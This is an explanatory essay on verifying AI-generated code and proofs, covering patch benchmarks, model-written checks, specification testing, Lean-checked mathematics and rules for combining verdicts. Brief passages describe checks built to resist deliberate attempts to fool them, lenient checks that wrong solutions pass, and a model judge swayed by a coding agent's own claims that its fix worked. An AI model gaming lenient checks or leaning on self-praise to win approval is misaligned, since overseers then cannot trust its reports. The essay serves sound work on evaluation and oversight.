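*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a rejected patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues report starting with 877 patches that had passed the official tests. Running all of each project's existing tests, instead of only the files changed in the original fix, exposed 68 more failures. The researchers then generated inputs that made 260 patches behave differently from the human fix, and 215 of those patches had passed every existing test.

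A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often in cases where the problem description doesn't specify what the program should do.

Suppose a benchmark rejected all 260, and the 77 were representative. At least 29% of the rejected patches would be incorrect, which is probably a higher share than among the remaining patches, so precision would probably rise. But the benchmark would also reject between 14 and 186 correct patches, depending on the undecided cases. More tests can't narrow that range, because someone has to decide what the requirement was.

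Tests built around the human fix may also misjudge other patches. A common way to judge a new test is to check whether it fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code, but candidate patches can differ from both versions. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore evaluates generated tests on 82,579 other patches for 619 problems. Wu and colleagues report that the best system's tests distinguished the original code from the human fix on 59.3% of problems, but on only 9.2% did they also give the right verdict on every sampled patch. This standard is demanding and gets harder to meet as more patches are sampled. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because they come from the official tests.

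### Checks written by models

*VerifierBench* measures whether a model can write a good check from scratch. The model receives the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the task, but no reference solution. It then writes a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers run this program on hidden examples, which include different valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the check. The benchmark has 222 tasks and 4,993 of these examples.

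All 19 models wrote checks that were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting valid ones. These results, for a selection of the models, are averages across the tasks:

| Model that wrote the checks | Valid solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
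| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

Such checks can still have high precision. If GPT-6-astra's rates applied to the thousand candidates in the worked example, its checks would accept 202 correct candidates and at most 38 wrong ones, a precision of about 84%. They would also reject 98 correct candidates.

In practice, though, most false rejects come from checks that reject every solution to their task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, about a third of the checks did this, and they accounted for over 93% of the false rejects. On the other tasks, its checks accepted nearly all valid solutions. This makes the average T misleading for a generator that can make many attempts. A check that accepts 67% of correct solutions to every task would soon accept one, but more attempts don't help on a task whose check rejects everything.

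The researchers found that 16 of these overly strict checks imposed conditions that the task didn't contain. One check for a banking task left a harmless lookup off its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine valid solutions, each of which used that lookup. Another was meant to count office items in an online shop but didn't include headphones.

The models could test their checks before submitting them. For 8 of the 16 checks, they tried only solutions that happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. They submitted the other 8 without seeing a correct solution pass, and said so in their final messages. Running one known correct solution would expose a check that rejects everything, but finding a narrower unnecessary condition requires several different valid solutions.

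More reasoning made little difference overall. On tasks where the check examines a list of function calls, one configuration with higher reasoning effort accepted 63 more valid examples, but it also accepted 128 more wrong ones and corrected only three earlier false accepts.

*Veritas* tries to improve such checks by giving a coding agent a list of the evidence the check will receive, a library of rules from the relevant field, and a short set of principles for writing checks. One principle is to make each condition as loose as possible while still separating correct from wrong solutions.

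The principles mattered most on τ²-bench. The researchers measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Veritas* reached 0.79, compared with 0.56 for the same coding agent without the additions. With the list of evidence and the rules but without the principles, agreement fell to 0.25. The agent used the extra information to write more conditions, which rejected more correct solutions.

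Even the full system was too strict on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, its checks rejected 97% of runs in which the agent did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. These figures come from 33 tasks and a single run.

### Why official checks err the other way

*Veritas* also audited the official checks of six benchmarks and found more that were too lenient than too strict. DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, has carefully written checks that are meant to accept any working solution. On 36 of its 106 audited tasks, the reference patch still earned full marks after the researchers removed one block of its changes. In another benchmark, a check on a data-processing task compared five totals but not the customer assigned to each transaction, so a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer" earned full marks.

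*VerifierBench* had to discard 35 Terminal-Bench tasks because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

One likely reason for the contrast is that check writers have different evidence. The author of an official check usually has a reference solution and will notice if the check rejects it, but may not notice if the check accepts a wrong solution that nobody has thought of. A model that writes a check without a reference solution has to guess what a correct result looks like, and a wrong guess can make the check reject every valid solution. In an airline task, for example, Claude Code assumed that a basic-economy passenger gets no free bags. The customer was a silver member entitled to one, so the check rejected the correct booking.

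The contrast is only a tendency. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many official tests that reject working patches, and *Veritas* audited a model judge that rejected correct paraphrases on 47 of 500 tasks. *Veritas* also used the official verdicts as its labels, after removing known errors. If an official check wrongly accepts a solution, a generated check that correctly rejects it is counted as wrong. This probably makes generated checks look somewhat stricter than they are, but it can't explain why they reject more than half of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

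## Using one check to examine another

A proof checker accepted P2, the program that returns the sum of the absolute values, because the specification was only "no element exceeds the result". One test of the specification would have shown that it is too weak, since the wrong answer 15 satisfies it for the list [5, 3, 7]. This test needs only an input and an output that somebody knows to be wrong for it, so it can be run without P2.

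Two checks work *in series* when the first examines an assumption that the second relies on. They work *in parallel* when each gives its own verdict on the candidate and an acceptance rule combines the verdicts. In series, the first check may never examine the candidate itself, but if it leads someone to repair a specification, every later proof that uses that specification improves.

| Assumption | Check that relies on it | A way to examine it |
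|---|---|---|
| The specification rejects wrong results | Proof | Run it on outputs known to be wrong |
| The tests notice mistakes | Tests | Plant faults in a correct program |
| The specification requires something | Proof | Try to prove that it is trivial |
| The specification matches the written requirement | Proof | Have a model translate it back into English |

### Running a specification on known outputs

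In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested the specifications for a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems. Each problem has an English description, a specification, a Rust program that the contest website accepted, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Verus, a verifier for Rust, checked the proofs.

A proof of this kind already examines the specification from one side. If the program is correct, a specification that contradicts its results can't be proved. A specification that is too weak, however, only makes the proof easier. To find those, the researchers collected an average of about 2,250 wrong outputs per problem, from three sources:

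- A language model wrote five plausible but faulty versions of the correct program. The researchers kept a version only if it passed some of the ordinary tests and failed others.
- A tool made small changes to the correct program's code, such as swapping one operator for another.
- Another program altered correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

A tool called Post2Exe then turned each postcondition into a program that checks whether the postcondition accepts a given input and output. It could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those accepted a wrong output. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. Its postcondition didn't rule out negative positions other than −1, so it accepted [−9, −8].

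Experts had already reviewed these specifications, and Verus had accepted a proof for each one, so the 60 failures are good evidence that running a specification finds mistakes that expert review and proof miss.

Post2Exe can't handle some postconditions, such as claims about infinitely many values. Two experts read each of the remaining 152 and found 13 that were too weak. They initially disagreed about 10 of the 13, so a single reader could easily have missed those 10. One of the disputed specifications let a program return an empty answer even when the problem had a solution. Post2Exe also helps least with hard problems, whose postconditions are the hardest to read. It converted about 95% of the postconditions for LeetCode's easy problems but 82% for its hard ones.

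When Xie and colleagues published the VeriContest benchmark in May 2026, the best model could prove only 13.8% of the programs correct on its first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of them correct, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Opus 5.5 could revise its proofs after an error, but writing the proof is clearly no longer the main obstacle on these problems, so the quality of the specifications matters more.

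Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate the specifications for their own verifier, which could have introduced new mistakes. They ran the restated versions on the benchmark's test cases, and 658 of 1,007 accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one. The tests couldn't settle the other 349, so an AI agent did most of the reviewing for those, and the reviews found no errors.

Some of those reviews covered only a sample, such as 20 of the 134 specifications in one group. If those 20 were chosen at random, finding no errors in them is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17 faulty specifications in the group.

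The proofs rely on a translation of the programs from Rust into Lean, which the researchers also tested. They ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 cases in total, and every result matched that of the original Rust program.

### Planting faults

*Mutation testing* examines tests in much the same way. Someone puts a fault into a correct program and runs the tests to see whether they fail.

P1, for example, replaces its stored number whenever it reaches a larger one. Deleting the comparison produces P3, which replaces the stored number at every step and returns the last element. P3 passes all three original tests, so the tests miss this planted fault.

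Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If a set of tests detects 80% of the planted faults and has found eight real ones, there were probably about ten in total, so about two remain. This assumes that real faults are as easy to detect as planted ones, which is doubtful when a tool plants them by swapping operators. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write faulty patches that passed the official tests in SWE-bench, which makes the faults harder to detect.

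A change that the tests miss isn't always a fault. Suppose P1 replaces its stored number when the new element is larger *or equal*. It still returns the largest number on every list, so no correct test can fail. Someone has to look at the missed changes and decide which matter.

### Proving that a specification is trivial

A specification can be so weak that every program meets it. This happens if no input satisfies the precondition or if every output satisfies the postcondition. With the precondition "the list has fewer than zero elements", all five programs in the small task would have valid proofs, because no list satisfies that precondition.

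A prover can look for both problems by trying to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. This requires no test cases and no knowledge of what the user wanted, but it finds only the most extreme mistakes. For example, the postcondition "no element exceeds the result" passes this check because it rejects 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], but it still accepts P2.

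The prover may also fail to detect a trivial specification that is written in a complicated way, so only a successful proof is conclusive.

### Translating a specification back into English

In back-translation, a language model receives the formal specification without the original description and explains in English what the specification requires. A person or another model then compares this explanation with the original description. The weak specification might become "returns a number at least as large as every element", which visibly differs from "return the largest number in a non-empty list".

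The translation into a formal statement can also hide a mistake. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

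If a model translates a false formal statement back into English as "for all natural numbers", the result matches the usual English wording of the theorem, and comparing the two doesn't reveal the mistake. Trying to prove the formal statement would expose it, because a false statement has no proof. Back-translation is probably most useful for catching missing conditions, which will be missing from the English too, and least useful for details that ordinary English leaves vague.

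### Clover: six comparisons that must all agree

Stanford AI Lab's *Clover*, an early system built on GPT-4, combined several of these methods into a complete procedure. Each candidate consists of a program, an English description and a formal specification, which Clover calls annotations. Clover compares every pair and accepts the candidate only if all six comparisons succeed.

Clover makes six comparisons, one of which is an ordinary proof. For the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one part from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. It uses tests to compare programs, the Dafny verifier to compare specifications and GPT-4 to compare descriptions.

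Suppose the candidate consists of P2, the description "returns the largest number in the list" and the weak specification "no element exceeds the result". The last column gives the likely outcomes, since most of them depend on what the model writes:

| Comparison | Procedure | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Program and specification | Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the specification | Agree |
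| Specification to program | The model writes a program from the specification, and tests compare it with P2 | Disagree, if the new program returns the largest number |
| Specification to description | The model describes the specification and compares the two descriptions | Disagree, because "at least as large as every element" isn't "the largest" |
| Description to specification | The model writes a specification from the description, and Dafny tries to prove the two equivalent | Disagree, because the new one requires the result to be in the list |
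| Program to description | The model describes P2 and compares the two descriptions | Disagree, because P2 adds numbers up |
| Description to program | The model writes a program from the description, and tests compare it with P2 | Disagree, because one returns 7 for [5, 3, 7] and the other 15 |

If the candidate contained P1 instead, only the specification would be wrong. Most of the comparisons would then probably succeed, but the two between the specification and the description should still fail, so Clover would reject the candidate even though its program is correct.

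Clover was tested on 60 short textbook programs, each with one correct version and three incorrect ones. With each comparison run once, it accepted 45 of the 60 correct versions (75%) and none of the 180 incorrect ones. Running each comparison ten times raised the number of correct versions accepted to 52 (87%), and Clover still accepted no incorrect ones.

By the 3/n calculation, 180 rejections in a row would rule out false accept rates above about 1.7% if the mistakes were independent. But three incorrect versions came from each of the 60 programs, so they provide less evidence. The programs were also very simple.

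Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) reused 59 of these programs in *VERINA*, a larger benchmark of 189 tasks. They criticise the original collection for being small and for combining specification writing and proof writing in a single task, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a model does badly. When they measured specifications separately, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 52.3% right. In Xie and colleagues' evaluation, the best model, GPT-5.5, got 57.2% right.

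These figures suggest that Clover would reject many more correct programs on harder problems. One of its comparisons succeeds only if the model writes a correct specification from the description. If a model does so 57% of the time, a single run of that comparison would fail for at least 43% of correct candidates. Repeated runs would recover some of those, and newer models probably write better specifications. Clover also relies on one model for most of its comparisons, so a mistake the model makes consistently could pass several of them.

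### VerusEval: screening specifications that a verifier accepted

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, applied three of these methods to the same large collection of specifications, which makes it possible to compare them. Five language models, working within four different systems, wrote specifications and proofs for 762 small Rust tasks. Each task came with a reference program and a reference specification. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 results. The researchers left out 53 of those because they lacked a runnable version of the function that the task asked for, and put the other 7,081 through three further screens:

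| Screen | What it flags | Flagged | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triviality | A precondition that Verus proves always false, or a postcondition that it proves always true | 104 (1.5%) | A specification that rules out something, but too little |
| Known cases | A correct result that the specification rejects, or a wrong result or invalid input that it accepts | 1,672 (23.6%) | Any mistake that none of the chosen cases exposes |
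| Comparison with the reference | A failure to prove that the two specifications are equivalent | 3,765 (53.2%) | Any mistake that the reference also contains |

Only 2,995 specifications, or 42.3%, passed all three screens. Another 3,790, or 53.5%, had at least one flag. The other 4.2% had no flags, but at least one screen didn't finish on each of them.

In a typical failure, a function was supposed to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The specification required the result to be as long as the shortest list but did not require it to be in the collection. For the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it therefore allowed the answer [9]. Verus accepted the program because its result always had the right length.

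#### What a flag means

The 53.5% of accepted specifications that were flagged may include correct ones, because the comparison with the reference requires four proofs, two for the preconditions and two for the postconditions, and Verus may fail to prove a true statement. For 55.0% of the flagged specifications, a failed proof was the only evidence of a fault. For 44.7% of them, or about 24% of all accepted specifications, the screens found firmer evidence, either a case that the specification got wrong or a proof that it was trivial.

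A specification can also differ from the reference by being more demanding. Verus proved that 1,599 of the 3,765 specifications that this comparison flagged guarantee at least as much as the reference. Some may impose unnecessary conditions, while others may be better than the reference.

The true share of faulty specifications could therefore be well above 24%, but the study doesn't establish how far above. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are now old, so the percentages probably don't describe current systems.

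The study suggests that acceptance by a verifier is not a good way to compare models. On the tasks where both could be scored, Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's work 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but the two models showed no clear difference in how well their specifications matched the references. As Vempaty and colleagues found with Dafny, a verifier can accept a large share of a model's work even when the specifications are weak.

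#### Planting faults in specifications

To measure what the known cases miss, Wang and colleagues took 395 specifications that had passed every case and been proved equivalent to the reference by Verus. They changed one condition at a time and kept a change only if Verus still accepted the program and confirmed that the specification's meaning had changed. The cases exposed 771 of the 943 altered specifications, or 81.8%.

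| Change to the specification | Altered specifications | Exposed by the known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes more inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition allows more inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition allows more outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition allows fewer outputs | 72 | 0 |

Some changes went undetected because the test cases were badly chosen. In one task, the precondition required a number N to be positive and an array to have length N. When the researchers deleted the requirement that N be positive, no test case revealed the change, because every invalid input also had an array of the wrong length and was still rejected.

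A good collection therefore includes cases that each break one condition and no others. Ye and colleagues give the example of a function that removes the element at position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], counting from 0. The correct result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Among the wrong outputs, [1, 2, 4] has the wrong length, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before the removed one, and [1, 2, 4, 4] changes one after it. A specification that omits one of these conditions accepts the output that breaks it.

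The last row of the table has a different cause. The correct results in the collection came from running the reference program, and each altered specification still had a valid proof that its own program satisfied it. If that program behaves like the reference program, the collected results can never contradict the stricter postcondition.

Suppose the task is to return the position of the largest number in a list, and any tied position is acceptable. If the reference program always returns the first one, a specification that demands the first one passes every case but would reject a correct program that returns the last. The collection of cases needs more than one correct answer to the same input to expose this error. SWE-bench has a similar problem when its tests require details of the human fix.

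#### Mistakes in the reference

The known cases and the comparison both depend on the reference specification being correct, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Wang and colleagues looked for suspicious references, such as those that several models had independently exceeded in the same way. They selected 61 of the 762 references, and reviewers judged 36 of them probably defective. Because the 61 were chosen for looking suspicious, this proportion can't be generalized to all the references.

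One of the 36 belonged to a function that returns the smallest number in an array. The reference did not require the result to be in the array, the same omission that lets P2 pass in the small task. Eleven accepted specifications, from five models, included the missing condition, and the comparison had flagged all of them. Verus proved ten of them equivalent to the repaired reference. The last one failed only because the comparison included empty arrays, which the function doesn't have to handle.

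In this case, the generated specifications revealed a mistake in the reference they were judged against. Agreement between models is a quick way to decide which references a person should read first, but it doesn't prove that a reference is wrong, since several models can add the same unnecessary condition.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

The same division of labour is possible in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the formal proof and a person can compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper.

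On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also made changes to 14 other manuscripts, including repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors.

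About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena reports that none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean hadn't accepted a wrong proof, because nobody had published a formal version of these proofs for it to check.

The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that Lean code kept errors out of the other manuscripts. All three stem from a single mistake, and a randomly placed mistake would have had a 55% chance of starting in a manuscript without code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign.

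The other half of the work, comparing the Lean statements with the theorems in the papers, was much less complete. By 12 November, according to Xena, nobody had done this systematically for many of the manuscripts. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

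OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena sees no particular reason to expect the remaining comparisons to fail. Still, the claim that the paper comes with Lean code is much weaker than the claim that Lean has checked its main result.

#### When the statement is hard to read

An expert can usually compare a short Lean statement with its English version quickly. This takes more work when the statement uses definitions that Lean's standard mathematics library doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's Lean statement depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions written by AI. According to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on that list.

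According to Xena, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a definition described one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. The proof is therefore a check on the definitions, just as the proofs in VeriContest are a check on the specifications.

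This check also catches errors in only one direction. A definition that is too broad would add groups that don't belong on the list, but the theorem would still be true. Finding that mistake requires reading the definitions or testing them on groups that should not qualify.

Someone also has to run the proof checker. Xena's post describes examining Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code, at the company's request. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so few readers of such a proof could repeat the check at home.

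### Where the chain ends

Each of these methods compares a written requirement with another text. At some point, a person has to decide whether the requirement states what they want.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a user's intent as the set of all programs that the user would be happy with. No procedure can test directly whether a program belongs to that set, because the set exists only in the user's mind. A written description usually leaves out part of the user's intent. For instance, "Create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify what the file should contain or who should own it. Many programs can satisfy a specification based on that sentence, and the user may want only a few of them.

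The Astrogator system handles requests to configure computers. It expresses each request as a formal query worded much like ordinary English. The user reads and confirms the query before the system checks any program against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. Those rates depend on the query being right, and the user is responsible for ensuring that it is.

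Clover has no such step. If a model misreads a request and then writes the program, the description and the specification from its own misreading, all three can agree. A user might ask for the "largest" number and mean the one furthest from zero. For the list [−9, 2], P1 returns 2 when the user wanted −9, even though P1 has passing tests, a valid proof and a specification that matches the request word for word. The user is more likely to notice the problem from that result than from the specification.

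## Rules for turning several verdicts into one decision

In the worked example, the tests accept 285 of the 300 correct candidates and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. Suppose a team adds a model judge that accepts 85% of correct candidates (T = 0.85) and 25% of wrong ones (F = 0.25). On its own, the judge would accept 255 correct and 175 wrong candidates, a precision of 59.3%, so it is weaker than the tests.

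Assume for now that the two checks' errors are independent given correctness. This means that the judge accepts 85% of correct candidates and 25% of wrong ones whether or not the tests accepted them. The thousand candidates then fall into four groups:

| Tests | Judge | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 242 | 35 | 87.4% |
| Accept | Reject | 43 | 105 | 28.9% |
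| Reject | Accept | 13 | 140 | 8.3% |
| Reject | Reject | 2 | 420 | 0.5% |

An acceptance rule for these two checks has to decide what happens to each group.

### All must accept

The strictest rule accepts a candidate only if every check accepts it. Here it accepts 242 correct and 35 wrong candidates. Precision rises from 67.1% with the tests alone to 87.4%, but false rejects rise from 15 to 58.

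Adding more checks raises precision further but also rejects more correct candidates. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that the number of independent checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds, so a few mediocre checks can produce high precision. Five independent judges like this one, without any tests, would reach 99.5% precision but accept only 133 of the 300 correct candidates. That precision is a best case, because *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) shows that the gain is smaller if the judges share blind spots.

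The rule must also cover checks that return no verdict. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a design for coordinating several models and checks, recommends *failing closed*, or counting a crash, a time-out or garbled output as a rejection. Suppose the tests crash on a random tenth of the candidates. Failing closed then accepts 218 correct and 32 wrong candidates, and precision stays at 87.4%. If the rule instead relies on the judge alone in those cases, it accepts 244 correct and 49 wrong candidates, and precision falls to 83.2%. Vercel sends such cases to a person, which avoids both the loss of correct candidates and the drop in precision but requires a review each time.

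### Any may accept

The most lenient rule accepts a candidate if at least one check does. In the example, it accepts 298 of the 300 correct candidates but also 280 wrong ones. Its precision is 51.5%, lower than that of either check alone.

Accepting a candidate that passes any one check works well when the checks miss many correct candidates but almost never accept a wrong one. Suppose 300 of a thousand candidate programs are correct, and two independent proof systems each accept 40% of the correct programs and 0.1% of the wrong ones. Either system alone would accept 120 correct programs. Accepting a program when either system does raises this to 192 and lets through only one or two wrong ones.

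If an output has to pass only one of several checks, a single weak check can let bad outputs through. The banking check that accepted either a database record or a suitable conversation had this fault.

### At least k of n

Between these extremes, a rule can require at least k acceptances from n checks. Suppose the team adds a second judge with the same error rates as the first, and all three checks are independent:

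| Acceptances required | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 206 | 9 | 95.9% |
| At least two | 289 | 96 | 75.0% |
| At least one | 300 | 385 | 43.8% |

Requiring two acceptances lets through four more correct candidates and 44 fewer wrong ones than using the tests alone.

A majority is not always a suitable choice for k, though it is a common one. Aksu's *Odds Law* shows that adding independent votes makes a majority more reliable only if each vote is right more than half the time. The average judge in Iyengar's study accepted just over half of the wrong answers, so a majority of independent judges like it would accept even more of them. If three quarters of a large group had to accept, the group would reject nearly all the wrong answers, because 75% lies between the judges' F and T.

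Counting votes also treats every check as equally reliable. If two acceptances are enough, the two judges can get a candidate accepted even if it fails the tests. This happens for 46 candidates, of which only 11 are correct. Requiring the tests and at least one judge to accept would exclude these 46 and raise precision from 75% to 82%, while still accepting 279 correct candidates.

### Cheap checks first

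A team that requires every check to accept can save money by stopping at the first rejection. Suppose the tests cost 1 cent per candidate and the judge costs 10 cents. Running both on all thousand candidates costs $110. If the judge receives only the 425 candidates that pass the tests, the total falls to $52.50, and the team accepts the same candidates. Running the judge first, then testing only the candidates it accepts, would cost $104.30.

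The cheapest check isn't always the best one to run first, since a check that rejects hardly anything saves little. If checks 1 and 2 cost c₁ and c₂ and accept shares a₁ and a₂ of all candidates, running check 1 first costs c₁ + a₁c₂ per candidate, and the reverse order costs c₂ + a₂c₁. Check 1 should therefore go first if

c₁ / (1 − a₁) < c₂ / (1 − a₂).

In words, the first check should have the lowest cost per rejection.

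Some systems use a score to decide where further checking is worthwhile. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) scores the actions a coding agent is considering, such as which file to inspect or edit, and uses the scores to choose which steps get additional verification.

When checking stops early, the team never learns what the later checks would have concluded about the rejected candidates, so it may not notice if the first check starts rejecting good work. Running the judge on a random sample of the candidates that the tests reject would help reveal this. The team should also measure the judge's F on wrong candidates that passed the tests, since those are the only wrong candidates it now receives.

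### Tests as a filter, then a judge's ranking

When a system must choose one of a generator's many attempts at a problem, it can use tests to remove some attempts and then submit the remaining one that a judge scores highest. Many attempts may pass the same tests, but a judge's numerical scores rarely tie, so they can usually identify a single best-scoring attempt.

A ranking always puts some candidate first, even if every candidate is wrong. The system therefore also needs a minimum score or another rule for when to submit nothing.

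Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied combining tests with a model judge in *R2E-Gym*. They built a coding agent on the open model Qwen2.5-Coder and had it make 26 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified. They trained a second agent to write new tests and also ran each project's existing tests. For the judge, they trained a smaller model on 5,700 earlier attempts, half of them successful, to predict whether an attempt had succeeded.

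| How the system chose a patch | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, with no choice | 34.4% |
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Judge alone | 42.8% |
| Tests and judge together | 51.0% |
| Always choosing a correct patch if there is one | 64.4% |

Combining the checks closed just over half of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice, while each check alone closed less than a third.

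The system first keeps the patches the judge scored highest, then discards any that do worse than the others on the existing tests. It ranks the rest by how many of the new tests they pass, and adds the judge's score, a number between 0 and 1, to that count to break ties.

Such ties are common. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best wrong one. A few tests accepted a wrong patch and rejected a correct one. Jain and colleagues call these tests "toxic" and suggest that starting with the patches the judge rates highest limits the damage. Leaving out that first step lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%, a difference of only about six problems.

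The judge has a different weakness: the agent's claims about its own work may affect the verdict. The judge receives the agent's whole record of its work, including its reasoning, as well as the patch. This record evidently contains useful evidence, such as the output of commands the agent ran, because the share of problems solved fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when Jain and colleagues trained a judge on the patch alone. But it also contains the agent's opinion of its own work. The judge accepted one wrong SymPy patch, and by a rough measure, the passages that most influenced its verdict included claims that the fix worked and handled edge cases. Tests are useful here because such claims can't affect their results.

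These results are from 2025, and newer agents solve far more of the benchmark in a single attempt. Later work supports combining tests with a judge but shows the limits of this judge. *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that the combination also improved selection in DeepSWE, a coding agent that shares its name with the benchmark mentioned earlier. *SWE-World* (2026) tried the R2E-Gym judge, without the tests, on patches from a newer agent that solved 55.0% of problems in one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts raised this to 59.4%, with little improvement after about the fifth. A new judge that predicts a test report before scoring the patch reached 68.2%, but it is more than twice as large, so the predicted report may not explain the whole difference.

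*SWE-RM* also argues that a judge can choose well between patches and still not be a good judge, and that its accuracy and calibration matter equally. Suppose a judge gives the correct patch a 3 and the wrong one a 2 on one problem, but a 9 and an 8 on another. It chooses correctly both times, but no threshold accepts both correct patches and rejects both wrong ones, so the scores can't reliably show whether to accept a single patch.

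### Weighted scores

A weighted rule gives each verdict as much influence as its error rates justify. Before any checks, the odds that a candidate in the worked example is correct are 3/7. Each verdict multiplies those odds by its probability for a correct candidate, divided by its probability for a wrong one:

| Verdict | Multiplies the odds by | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 | +1.56 |
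| Tests reject | 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625 | −2.77 |
| Judge accepts | 0.85 / 0.25 = 3.4 | +1.22 |
| Judge rejects | 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2 | −1.61 |

If both accept, the odds become

3/7 × 4.75 × 3.4 ≈ 6.92,

and the probability that the candidate is correct is 6.92 / 7.92, or 87.4%. This matches the share in the first table because both calculations assume independence.

Multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a weighted rule can use the logarithms as weights, add them up, and accept a candidate if the total is high enough. According to *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce noticed this property in 1878 and called the logarithm the "weight of evidence". In the example, failing the tests counts for more than passing them because very few correct candidates fail.

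The same method works for scores. In an earlier section's invented example, the judge gave 9 or 10 to 60% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, so a score in that range multiplies the odds of being correct by 12. It gave 7 or 8 to 30% of correct candidates and 15% of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 2. For a candidate that has passed the tests, a 9 or 10 means a 96% chance of being correct, and a 7 or 8 means 80%. Recording every score of 7 or more as "accept" would lose this difference.

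The weights are only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate them, and those rates may be wrong for a new generator. If two checks tend to make the same mistakes, adding both weights counts some of the evidence twice.

### Weaver: estimating weights with few labels

Measuring T and F normally requires many labelled candidates. Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, a system that estimates T and F mostly from how often the checks agree.

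Let aᵢ be the share of candidates that check i accepts and aᵢⱼ the share that checks i and j both accept. If their errors are independent given correctness, then

aᵢ = pTᵢ + (1 − p)Fᵢ

aᵢⱼ = pTᵢTⱼ + (1 − p)FᵢFⱼ.

Subtracting aᵢaⱼ from the second equation gives

aᵢⱼ − aᵢaⱼ = p(1 − p)(Tᵢ − Fᵢ)(Tⱼ − Fⱼ).

The left side is how much more often the two checks accept the same candidate than they would by chance. The right side depends on how well each check separates correct candidates from wrong ones. Three checks form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown differences.

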